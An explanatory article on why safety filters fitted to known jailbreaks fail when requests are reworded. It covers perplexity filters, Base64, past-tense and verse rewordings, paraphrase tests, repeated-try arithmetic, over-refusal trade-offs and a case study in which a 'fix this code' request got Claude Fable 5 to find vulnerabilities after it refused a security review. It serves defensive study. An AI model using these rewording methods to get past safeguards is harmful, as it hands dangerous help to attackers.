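# Why safety filters built for specific attacks can be bypassed by rewording, and why general countermeasures create new attack surfaces

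## What safety filters do, and what makes a defence narrow or general

A safety filter is the part of an AI system that allows or blocks a user's request or the system's answer to it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run safety filters alongside their large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, because a model that can help a student with chemistry may also be able to help someone make a weapon. The filter is usually a classifier, a smaller model that developers train on labelled examples to sort text into categories. Developers also train the main model to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training.

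A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks reword a request without changing what it asks for. Developers can build a narrow defence against the wordings they have already seen, but attackers can still use others. A broader defence tends to block more harmless work and add parts that attackers can target. How much either problem matters depends on where the defence sits in the system and what its developers meant it to catch.

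### One request through a deployed system

A user who asks a chatbot to help troubleshoot an experiment on a respiratory virus could be a doctoral student or someone who intends harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the company's flagship model that September, lists this kind of question among the "dual-use" lab work that the model's filters restrict for ordinary users. Dual-use work can serve both good and harmful ends.

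The input filter receives the user's message. At OpenAI, a fast topical classifier checks only whether the message concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. The virus question concerns biology, so the classifier escalates it to a guard model, a language model that serves as a safety filter for another model. OpenAI's guard model compares the content with a written taxonomy of threats. An input filter can also redirect a request instead of blocking it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers passed flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so that the user still got an answer.

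The main model receives the request and the conversation around it, and its refusal training influences whether it declines, gives a safe general answer, or complies. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers, hoping that the two will not fail on the same requests.

While the model writes, a further check can run on its activations, the internal numbers it computes. In OpenAI's version, a classifier looks for activation patterns that suggest a harmful answer is coming. If it finds one, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models, and it reserves them for higher-risk uses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, describes an arrangement that uses less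 compute. A linear probe, which is roughly a weighted sum of activations, scores every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

The output filter examines the answer. At OpenAI, the same topical classifier and guard model scan the generated text, and the guard model blocks any response that falls in a high-risk part of the taxonomy. Our virus question may look innocent and still produce an answer that the output filter blocks.

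The last stage is reviewing logs for misuse that can't be seen in any single exchange. OpenAI escalates accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, who may find repeated attempts to get actionable help. The company can then restrict or ban the account. It can also make an earlier stage stricter. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refuses a wider range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

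Using several safeguards in a row (defence in depth) helps most when they miss different things. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how the previous flagship's monitoring system performed on a deliberately difficult test set. The system caught 87.7% of biology cases from the prompt, 89.7% from the generated answer and 94.8% overall. For cybersecurity, the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. If "overall" means that at least one of the two checks flagged the case, as it seems to, independent checks would have caught about 99% in biology and 95% in cybersecurity. The lower actual rates suggest that the two checks miss many of the same cases, especially in cybersecurity.

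### Jailbreaks and how testers count them

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, formally defines a jailbreak. An attacker starts with a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse, applies a transformation T, and sends T(P) instead. The jailbreak succeeds if the answer fulfils the intent of P. A human or automated grader therefore compares the answer with P and ignores T(P), since the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

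*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a separate survey of filters, gives two conditions that an attack on a filtered model must meet: the filter must allow the exchange, and the main model must still produce something harmful. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in a test that obtain a harmful answer. It can be well below the share that gets past an input filter, because the main model may refuse what the filter let through. A false alarm is a harmless request that a filter blocks. Over-refusal is the wider tendency of a model or filter to turn down harmless requests.

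A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests without being redesigned for each, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than a narrower one. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns with the model. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak at every turn spends more effort and gets worse results from the model.

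An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that rely on the same kind of change to the request. Xu and colleagues count seven. One makes small edits to the surface of the text, such as reordering words or adding separators. Another spreads the request over many turns of conversation, and a third uses a second language model to paraphrase the request until a version works. Wang and colleagues divide much the same attacks differently, into five groups. The borders between families are partly a matter of convention, so whether a defence "covers" a family depends partly on how that family is defined.

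A static test, one of the two main kinds of test for a defence, uses a fixed list of attacks made without regard to that defence. OpenAI assembled such a list for Astra from prompts that attacker models had written to get past GPT models. Half came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of the training data. With the filters switched off, Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, so roughly 8.5% and 41% of the attacks succeeded. We can infer little about ordinary traffic from these rates, because every prompt on the list was an attack.

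An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to suit it. OpenAI simulates this with attackers that respond to the model's answers over several turns, and it allows them n attempts. The defence succeeds only if all n attempts fail. Even if each attempt had only an independent 1% chance of success, the defence would survive 100 attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99^100), and a real attacker learns from the failures.

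### Two meanings of "narrow"

People call a defence narrow for two reasons. It may recognise little beyond one family of attack prompts. Or it may cover only one harmful subject, such as chemical weapons, but be meant to block requests about that subject in any wording. A defence can be narrow in either sense, both or neither.

The perplexity filter targets one kind of attack but covers requests for any kind of harm. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. Some automated attacks append a string of near-gibberish to a request, which raises its perplexity. Wang and colleagues point out that the filter is useful only against attacks with such unreadable endings. The same request in fluent English has an ordinary perplexity and passes the filter.

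The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June 2026 is narrow in both respects, because it targets one technique within one subject. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and Anthropic trained the classifier to block the behaviour in the report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that specific technique over 99% of the time, but also causes more false alarms in routine coding and debugging.

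Anthropic's earlier filter for chemical weapons questions does the opposite, covering a narrow harm but a broad range of wordings. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested this filter on a Claude model, using jailbreaks held out of training. Some used entirely new strategies, and others were designed specifically to get around classifiers. The filter held up against a diverse set of them. Missing a request for ransomware would not be a failure, because the filter was built only for chemical weapons.

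A guard model that works from a written policy is broad in both respects, at least by design. The operator can write a policy on any subject, and the model judges the meaning of the content against it, without a list of known attacks. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one such model, whose larger version reached F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% on two public moderation test sets (F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flagged items that are truly harmful). OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, so breadth can reduce accuracy. Moderation scores of this kind also don't measure resistance to a determined attacker.

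A defence is narrow, in the sense that matters for rewording, if its developers built and tested it against particular attack families. Developers intend a general safeguard to stop a class of harm, which may itself be small, however the user phrases the request. Anthropic also uses "narrow" differently, for jailbreaks that unblock only one specific behaviour.

### The threshold and the arithmetic of rare harm

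A classifier gives text a score, which is higher when the text looks more harmful. The developer picks a threshold, and the filter blocks whatever scores above it. Anthropic describes the threshold as adjustable, and for Fable 5 it deliberately set it low enough to also catch many requests that are probably harmless (the safety margin).

Because harmful requests are rare, even a filter with low error rates can block mostly harmless requests. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests, misses 5, and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in fifty of the requests it blocks is harmful.

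The numbers are invented, but they are not far-fetched. OpenAI forecast before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy, or 86 in a million. (That forecast counts the model's outputs, whereas the example counts requests.)

The effect of moving the threshold depends on how the scores are spread. In the simple case where the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves of the same width, the two rates in the example place the centres of the curves about 4.2 standard deviations apart. The other rows of the table follow from that distance.

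| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped (of 100) | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocked for each harmful stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 82 | 18 | 500 | 6 |
| As in the example | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 53 |
| Lower | 99 | 1 | 29,000 | 293 |

Lowering the threshold stops four more harmful requests but blocks about 24,000 more harmless ones, or about 6,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. Raising it spares 4,500 harmless users but lets through 13 more harmful requests. The best row depends on how much damage a missed request could do. Even the top row may be too strict for rude jokes, while someone could reasonably defend the bottom row for requests for help with a pandemic pathogen.

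Tests of real systems show a similar trade-off. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the safeguarded versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on a mixture of harmful and benign biology requests, and OpenAI published the results. Astra's configuration refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol's. But it also refused 4.7% of the benign requests, compared with about 1% for Sol's. The two systems differ in more than a threshold, so the comparison cannot isolate the threshold's effect.

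Developers can do better than move along one curve if they find a score that separates the two groups more cleanly, or if they check some exchanges more closely than others. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* takes the second approach. Its probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the whole system refuses 0.05%, so out of a million exchanges about 55,000 would get a closer look and about 500 would be refused. The probe can have a low threshold because its false alarms mostly just use extra computing time. The larger classifier can't catch the probe's misses, however, because exchanges that the probe passes never reach it. Developers can also redraw the boundary after launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an updated classifier that triggers on far fewer benign biology questions than the one the company launched with.

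All of these figures assume that the scores of harmful requests stay fixed, but rewording changes them. In the bell-curve example, suppose attackers find a phrasing that lowers the score of every harmful request by two standard deviations. The filter then stops 36 of the 100 instead of 95. To get back to 95 by moving the threshold alone, the developer would have to block about 282,000 of the million requests.

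## How rewording gets a request past a filter fitted to known attacks

A developer builds a filter against a known attack family by collecting examples of the attack and training a classifier to tell them apart from a set of harmless requests. The classifier learns whatever features separate the two sets, even if they have nothing to do with harm. Suppose every attack in the collection gives the model a role to play, and none of the harmless requests does. A classifier that flags all role-play will make no mistakes on this data. In use, it will block a teacher who asks the model to play a Roman senator, and let through a harmful request that doesn't include a role. Machine learning researchers call such a feature a shortcut. Testing on fresh examples from the same collection won't expose the shortcut, because it works on those too.

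*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of false alarms that look like the result of shortcuts. The system it describes compares each prompt with about 2,400 stored jailbreak prompts and flags close matches, so it depends on its examples much as a trained classifier does. It flagged a software engineer's request for a debugging exercise for interns because a stored prompt casts the model as a coding mentor. It also flagged a travel guide's request for a one-day tour of Rome because a stored prompt was about planning a trip. Judging by the passages printed in the paper, these two stored prompts were harmless too and had ended up in a public collection of jailbreaks. The system blocked only 1.6% of 1,000 harmless test prompts, but only about a tenth of the 1,000 involved role-play.

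The same team measured how well existing filters catch each attack family and found large differences that a single average over all attacks would not show. PromptGuard, a small input filter from Meta, caught every prompt that used either of two well-known role-play templates, but none of the prompts in Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters and digits. Llama Guard 4, Meta's larger guard model, caught all of the Base64 prompts but only 49% and 65% of those using the two templates.

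An attack is easiest to filter when its prompts resemble one another. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models. The most successful attack averaged an 87% success rate with no extra defence. It builds its prompts from human-written seeds, which makes them similar, and PromptGuard cut its success rate to 0%. Two other attacks use a language model to rewrite each request in varied, natural prose, and they still succeeded more than 15% of the time with all eight tested defences switched on. An attack's success against an unfiltered model therefore doesn't reliably predict its success against a filtered one.

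Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *DoubtProbe* that developers can never keep up with attackers by adding more kinds of attack to the training data, because attackers can keep the same goal and reorganise how they express it.

### The perplexity filter

The perplexity filter was designed in 2023 to use a shortcut, detecting the near-gibberish that some automated attacks append to a request. In an attack published earlier that year, a search procedure picks about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for their effect on the model, regardless of whether they make sense.

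For a text x of t tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, define perplexity as

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it, and the sum runs over all t tokens. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Now take a 20-token request of that kind and append 20 gibberish tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The perplexity rises to about 447.

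An attacker could try to dilute the gibberish by putting ordinary text in front of it. In this example, 180 tokens of ordinary text lower the perplexity to about 37. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) therefore also tested a windowed version of the perplexity filter, which scores the text ten tokens at a time. A window that falls inside the gibberish still has a perplexity of 10,000, however long the rest of the prompt is.

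Alon and Kamfonas generated over 1,400 attack prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. Some harmless prompts did too, especially very short ones and those containing code, mathematics or languages other than English. Alon and Kamfonas got better results by training a classifier on both perplexity and length, since the attacks were long and the harmless prompts with the highest perplexity tended to be short. They report that it caught 355 machine-made attacks in the test data and missed 4. It also missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people, because their perplexity was no higher than that of ordinary text.

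The filter misses fluent attacks because of how researchers set its threshold. Jain and colleagues set it at the highest perplexity of any prompt in a standard set of plainly worded harmful requests, so every request in that set passes the filter. This is sensible as long as refusal training stops the plain requests and the filter only has to catch the gibberish that would disable the refusal. But the filter does not stop a fluent attack that gets past refusal training.

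The filter did well against the kind of attack it was built for. At most 1% of the gibberish attacks got past it on any of five small models, although the windowed version also blocked about 9% of ordinary instructions, which the authors thought too many for a filter that discards what it flags. They then simulated an adaptive attacker, who searches for a string that disables refusals and also has low perplexity. The new strings nearly always passed the plain filter and passed the windowed one about 20% of the time, but they had lost almost all of their effect on the model. So the filter hindered attackers who relied on this kind of search, but it doesn't hinder an attacker who writes the prompt by hand or has a language model write it.

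Google's engineers later found the same pattern when defending Gemini against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

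### Mismatched generalisation

Refusal training changes the main model itself, which can read verse, code and dozens of languages but often fails to recognise a harmful request written in one of these forms. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers an explanation, which it calls mismatched generalisation. During pretraining, a model learns language from an enormous and varied body of text. Developers then teach it to refuse, using a much smaller and narrower set of examples. The model ends up able to answer requests in many forms that never came up in its safety training, and its refusals don't extend to those forms.

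Wei and colleagues' clearest example was Base64, a text encoding. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of early 2023, had learned it well enough in pretraining to follow instructions written in it. Safety training probably included nothing like it, and both models answered encoded requests of a kind they refused in plain English. Wei and colleagues also describe a separate weakness, competing objectives, in which a prompt brings the model's training to be helpful and follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse. With attacks based on these two weaknesses, they got answers to all 32 harmful requests in a set they had adapted from the companies' own safety testing. The companies already knew about those requests but had not prepared the models for the new forms.

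A rewording succeeds if the safeguard fails to recognise the request but the main model can still interpret it. A separate filter is often much smaller than the main model, so there are more rewordings that only the main model can interpret. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They also warn that a larger model may be harder to protect because it can interpret more forms of language, unless developers extend its safety training to match.

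Attackers can also combine changes. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time may work when combined, because the combination is less similar to anything in the safety training.

### The past-tense study

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, showed that a change of grammar could be enough, without an exotic encoding such as Base64. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each of 100 harmful requests, in ten categories, into a question about the past, up to 20 times. They counted a request as a success if any version obtained a harmful answer. The table gives the results for some of the models, with GPT-4 as the judge.

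| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The success rates depend on the judge. When Llama-3 70B graded the same answers, the past-tense rate fell to 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Allowing 20 tries also raises the rates somewhat, but a single past-tense version already succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o.

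The clearest example in the table of a narrow defence failing is R2D2, which did worst of all against the change of tense. Its developers had trained it specifically to withstand the gibberish attack. Similarly, OpenAI had apparently dealt with the gibberish attack by the time it released GPT-4o, but the model was still highly vulnerable to the change of tense, a simpler attack. Gibberish strings that other researchers had prepared against an older model worked on GPT-4o only 1% of the time, compared with 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

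In the study, past-tense rewording also got many requests past the separate input filters that OpenAI had placed in front of its o1 models. On average, these filters blocked 78% of the present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had no access to the filters and had not designed the rewordings to avoid them.

It's less clear why tense matters so much. Refusal training in English carries over fairly well to other languages, and the paper suggests that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but differently in different tenses. The attack worked less well on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because such requests contain telltale words that remain when the tense changes. The future tense may have worked less well because safety training included more hypothetical and future requests, or because models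 treat questions about history as more innocent. If the second explanation is right, the models were giving far too much weight to a real sign of intent, since people who ask how something happened in the past usually are more innocent than people who ask how to do it now.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then repaired the weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They tested it on the other 50. To limit over-refusal, they mixed in varying amounts of ordinary conversation, and they measured it on 100 harmless requests chosen for their similarity in topic to the harmful ones.

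| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair works on past-tense requests the model hadn't seen. However, the training mix that first brought the attack's success rate down to zero also made the model refuse more than a fifth of the borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. Ordinary users ask fewer borderline questions than this test included, so they would see a smaller increase in refusals, and the authors expect that more training data would improve the trade-off. They did not test whether the repair also helped the model resist other rewordings.

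### Verse and other styles

The past-tense study tested models from 2024 or earlier. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested harmful requests in verse on 25 models from nine companies, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers first wrote 20 poems by hand, which obtained harmful answers 62% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0% on GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model.

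A larger experiment compared verse directly with prose. The researchers took 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a public test of model safety, and had a language model convert them to verse with one fixed set of instructions. Each tested model received the prose and verse versions of every prompt once.

| Company | Success in prose | Success in verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
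| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

"Universal" in the paper's title is too strong. Attack success rates for OpenAI and Anthropic models rose several-fold or doubled but stayed below 10%, and on Claude Haiku 4.5 verse lowered the rate from 2.3% to 0.6%. These models were given the same poems as the others, so the weakness evidently depends a good deal on the developer's safety training.

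Small models from OpenAI and Anthropic resisted requests written in verse better than the companies' larger models did. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that the small models may have failed to understand the request in the poem, or may refuse when an input looks odd. The first explanation would fit the two conditions for a successful rewording, because a model can't comply with a request it doesn't understand.

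The success rates call for some caution. Three language models judged the answers, and each was either among the 25 models tested or from the same family as one of them. They could count an answer as unsafe if it engaged willingly with the request, even if it gave no useful instructions. The paper describes its figures as a probable lower bound, but also notes that judges of this kind tend to report too many unsafe answers. The comparison between prose and verse is more reliable than either figure alone, because the same judges graded both. The models ran with their providers' default settings, so the comparison doesn't measure what further filters would have caught.

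*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) attributes the success of verse attacks mainly to mismatched generalisation, because poetry is plentiful in pretraining text but scarce in safety training. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) finds, in experiments that remove poetic devices from the prompts, that no single device is necessary or sufficient for the attack to work. A filter that looked for rhyme, for example, would therefore miss other poems that work just as well, and it would also block many harmless poems.

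*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested other styles, using a language model to rewrite AILuminate prompts in five of them, including narrative, theological argument and bureaucratic prose. Across 31 models, the original prompts succeeded 3.8% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55% (37% to 65%, depending on the style). Anthropic's models again did best, with an attack success rate of 16.7%, compared with around 42% for OpenAI's.

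These numbers measure more than the effect of rewording, because each recast prompt also gives the model a scholarly task to perform on the text, and performing it well produces the harmful answer. The prompts therefore combine competing objectives with an unfamiliar style. The added task may explain why OpenAI's models did so much worse here than with verse, though the two studies also used different models and judges. Galisai and colleagues present the benchmark as a test of both weaknesses, and their results can't show how much each contributes.

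### When rewording weakens the attack

Ordinary paraphrase, a milder change than verse, can also defeat a filter that looks for set phrases. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested a filter with eight such patterns on 60 attack prompts and on 300 paraphrases of them by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Paraphrasing reduced the share of attacks blocked from 20% to 5% for jailbreaks, and from 25% to zero for attempts to extract the system's hidden instructions.

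The experiment was small (the 20% is 4 of 20 prompts). Maiorano had also told the paraphrasing model to avoid the original trigger words, so some drop was almost guaranteed. The test measured only what the filter blocked, not how many of the paraphrases would still have obtained a harmful answer from a real model.

Chang and colleagues tracked paraphrased attacks through to the model's answer. Their system checks each prompt for similarity to stored jailbreaks, compares it with summaries of known attack strategies, and then checks the model's answer. The team took 1,440 jailbreak prompts and had a language model replace words in each with synonyms until the prompt passed the similarity check, for up to 20 rounds.

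Only 232 of the paraphrased prompts (16.1%) got past that check. The strategy check stopped all but 48 of these (3.3% of the total), and 20 (1.4%) obtained a harmful answer. Of the original prompts, 6.9% got through both input checks and 4.9% obtained a harmful answer, so paraphrasing cut the attackers' success rate by more than two thirds.

Part of the reduction came from the input checks, which let through fewer of the paraphrased prompts. But the paraphrased prompts that got through were also less effective. By these figures, about 71% of the original prompts that passed both input checks succeeded, compared with 42% of the paraphrased ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that the synonyms damaged the features that had made the jailbreaks work.

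This is plausible because a jailbreak often depends on its exact wording. The gibberish attack is the extreme case, since replacing its tokens with sensible words removes the attack. Jain and colleagues proposed a defence in which a language model paraphrases every incoming prompt. They hoped this would remove any attack while keeping the prompt's meaning. They found the defence promising, although paraphrasing sometimes made answers to harmless prompts worse.

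Rewording can also make a request vaguer, and a vaguer request may get a vaguer answer that is harmless enough for the model to give but of little use to the attacker. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that the o1 models' answers to past-tense questions often contained general information where the original request had asked for something specific. A strange enough rewording may also confuse the model.

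The *GuardrailAgent* result can be reconciled with the verse and past-tense studies. Those studies started from plain requests that the models nearly always refused, so rewording could hardly lower the success rate. Chang and colleagues started from prompts that already contained jailbreaks, which rewording could damage. They aimed to keep the intent of each jailbreak, but their procedure measured only how similar each new version was to the stored prompts and stopped once the similarity was low enough. A more capable attacker would also have tried each version against the other checks and the target model. The target was ChatGLM3-6B, an old and small model that the team chose for its weak built-in protection, and a stronger model might have understood more of the paraphrases. The result does show that the share of rewordings that pass one filter can be much larger than the share that succeed,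 in this case more than ten times as large.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Like the attacker with 100 attempts in the earlier example, an attacker can try many rewordings, since a language model can produce them with little effort. Suppose a filter lets through 5% of the rewordings of a harmful request, and the tries are independent. If the attacker makes 50 tries, the chance that they all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 92%. Fourteen tries are enough for a better than even chance.

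A prompt that gets past the filter must also get a harmful answer from the model. If 42% of the prompts that pass do so, as in the paraphrase test by Chang and colleagues, the success rate per try falls to about 2%, and an attacker who makes 50 tries has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

Even this overstates the attacker's chances, because the tries aren't independent. Rewordings of one request share a subject and often a style, so a filter that blocks one is likely to block the next. Some requests are also much harder to disguise than others. In the past-tense study, a single try on GPT-4o succeeded for 57% of requests. If the tries were independent, at least one of five would have succeeded for over 98% of requests, and at least one of 20 for almost all of them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 88% after 20 tries, and for many models the success rate began to level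 off after about ten.

A developer who knows only the average success rate of a single rewording can't work out how well a filter will hold up against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose 5% of rewordings pass on average. If every request has the same 5% chance on each try, fifty tries will get about 92% of requests past the filter. If instead one request in ten passes half the time and the other nine never pass, the average is still 5%, but fifty tries will get only about 10% of requests through. Any variation of this sort between requests lowers the success rate of repeated tries.

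Attackers who keep failing can improve their chances by changing methods. Someone who has failed 20 times with past-tense requests will probably gain more from trying verse than from another past-tense version, and can also learn from which versions came closest. The developer can limit the number of tries. Fifty blocked requests on the same subject from one account are easy to notice, and limiting requests or suspending the account works equally well however the attacker words the next one.

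## When the harmless and the harmful request ask for the same work: the Claude Fable 5 case

The rewordings described so far all hide something from the safeguard. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without hiding anything, by asking the model to fix some code. The US government restricted the model three days after its release, and Anthropic took it offline for almost three weeks.

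### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. It went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, while Fable 5 was available to everyone. Before the release, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model. Cybersecurity skills are dual-use, so it is hard to make a safeguard both strong and precise. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem.

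According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June to share its researchers' report on jailbreaking the model. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

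The export control directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it would comply but disagreed that a narrow potential jailbreak justified recalling the model.

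On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier added to block Amazon's technique.

### A request with nothing to decode

Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted more. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues, but it fixed the code when they then asked it to. It took them several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the patches.

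Verse and Base64 can defeat a safeguard because the safeguard fails to recognise what the user is asking for. "Fix this code", however, is plain English and describes exactly what the researchers wanted the model to do. Software engineers routinely make the same request. But a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could therefore use the request to find flaws.

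Suppose an online shop checks that customers have logged in before it shows them an order, but doesn't check that the order is theirs. A model that fixes the shop's code will add the missing check, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what was missing. A careful engineer will also want a test that logs in as one customer, requests another customer's order and passes only if the shop refuses. The same test retrieves the other customer's order from a shop that hasn't installed the fix.

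This overlap may explain why accounts of Amazon's report differ. Moussouris describes scripts that test patches, while Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Both could be describing the same script.

An attack usually takes more work than this. The attacker may still have to turn a crash into control of the machine, move through the victim's network and avoid detection. A filter has a better chance at those later stages, because fewer of the people asking for help with them are fixing their own software.

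It is debatable whether Amazon's technique was a jailbreak. If the harmful request was "find the flaws", the patches fulfilled its intent, as the earlier definition requires. But Moussouris says the request to fix code was not a bypass, because helping defenders this way is the most valuable thing a model can do for security.

More training examples would not solve this problem, although they did solve the past-tense one. The examples would be ordinary requests to fix code, so a classifier trained to block them would learn to block ordinary work.

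If 1,000 people paste in the same file and ask the model to fix it, and one of them plans to attack whoever runs the code, a filter that checks only the message has to treat all 1,000 alike. In terms of the earlier bell-curve example, the distance between the two groups is zero. To tell them apart, the developer needs information from outside the message, such as who the user is, who owns the code or what the account has done before. Real requests are rarely identical, and an attacker may reveal signs of their intent later in a long session, but no rule about how people ask for a fix will separate the two groups cleanly.

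### The safety margin

Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers sort requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until it has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
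| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Amazon's first request, for a security review, falls under low-risk dual use if other models could find the same flaws. The second request looks benign, but nobody had told the model where the flaws were, so it first had to find them, which is the same dual-use work as in the first request.

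The boundary between low-risk and high-risk searches is even harder to enforce from the request alone, because it depends on whether other models could find the same flaw. The classifier can't determine that before anyone has found the flaw.

With the safety margin, the classifier lets a request through only if it looks clearly safe, so it still blocks a dangerous request that looks somewhat safer than it is. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It expected the resulting false alarms to frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

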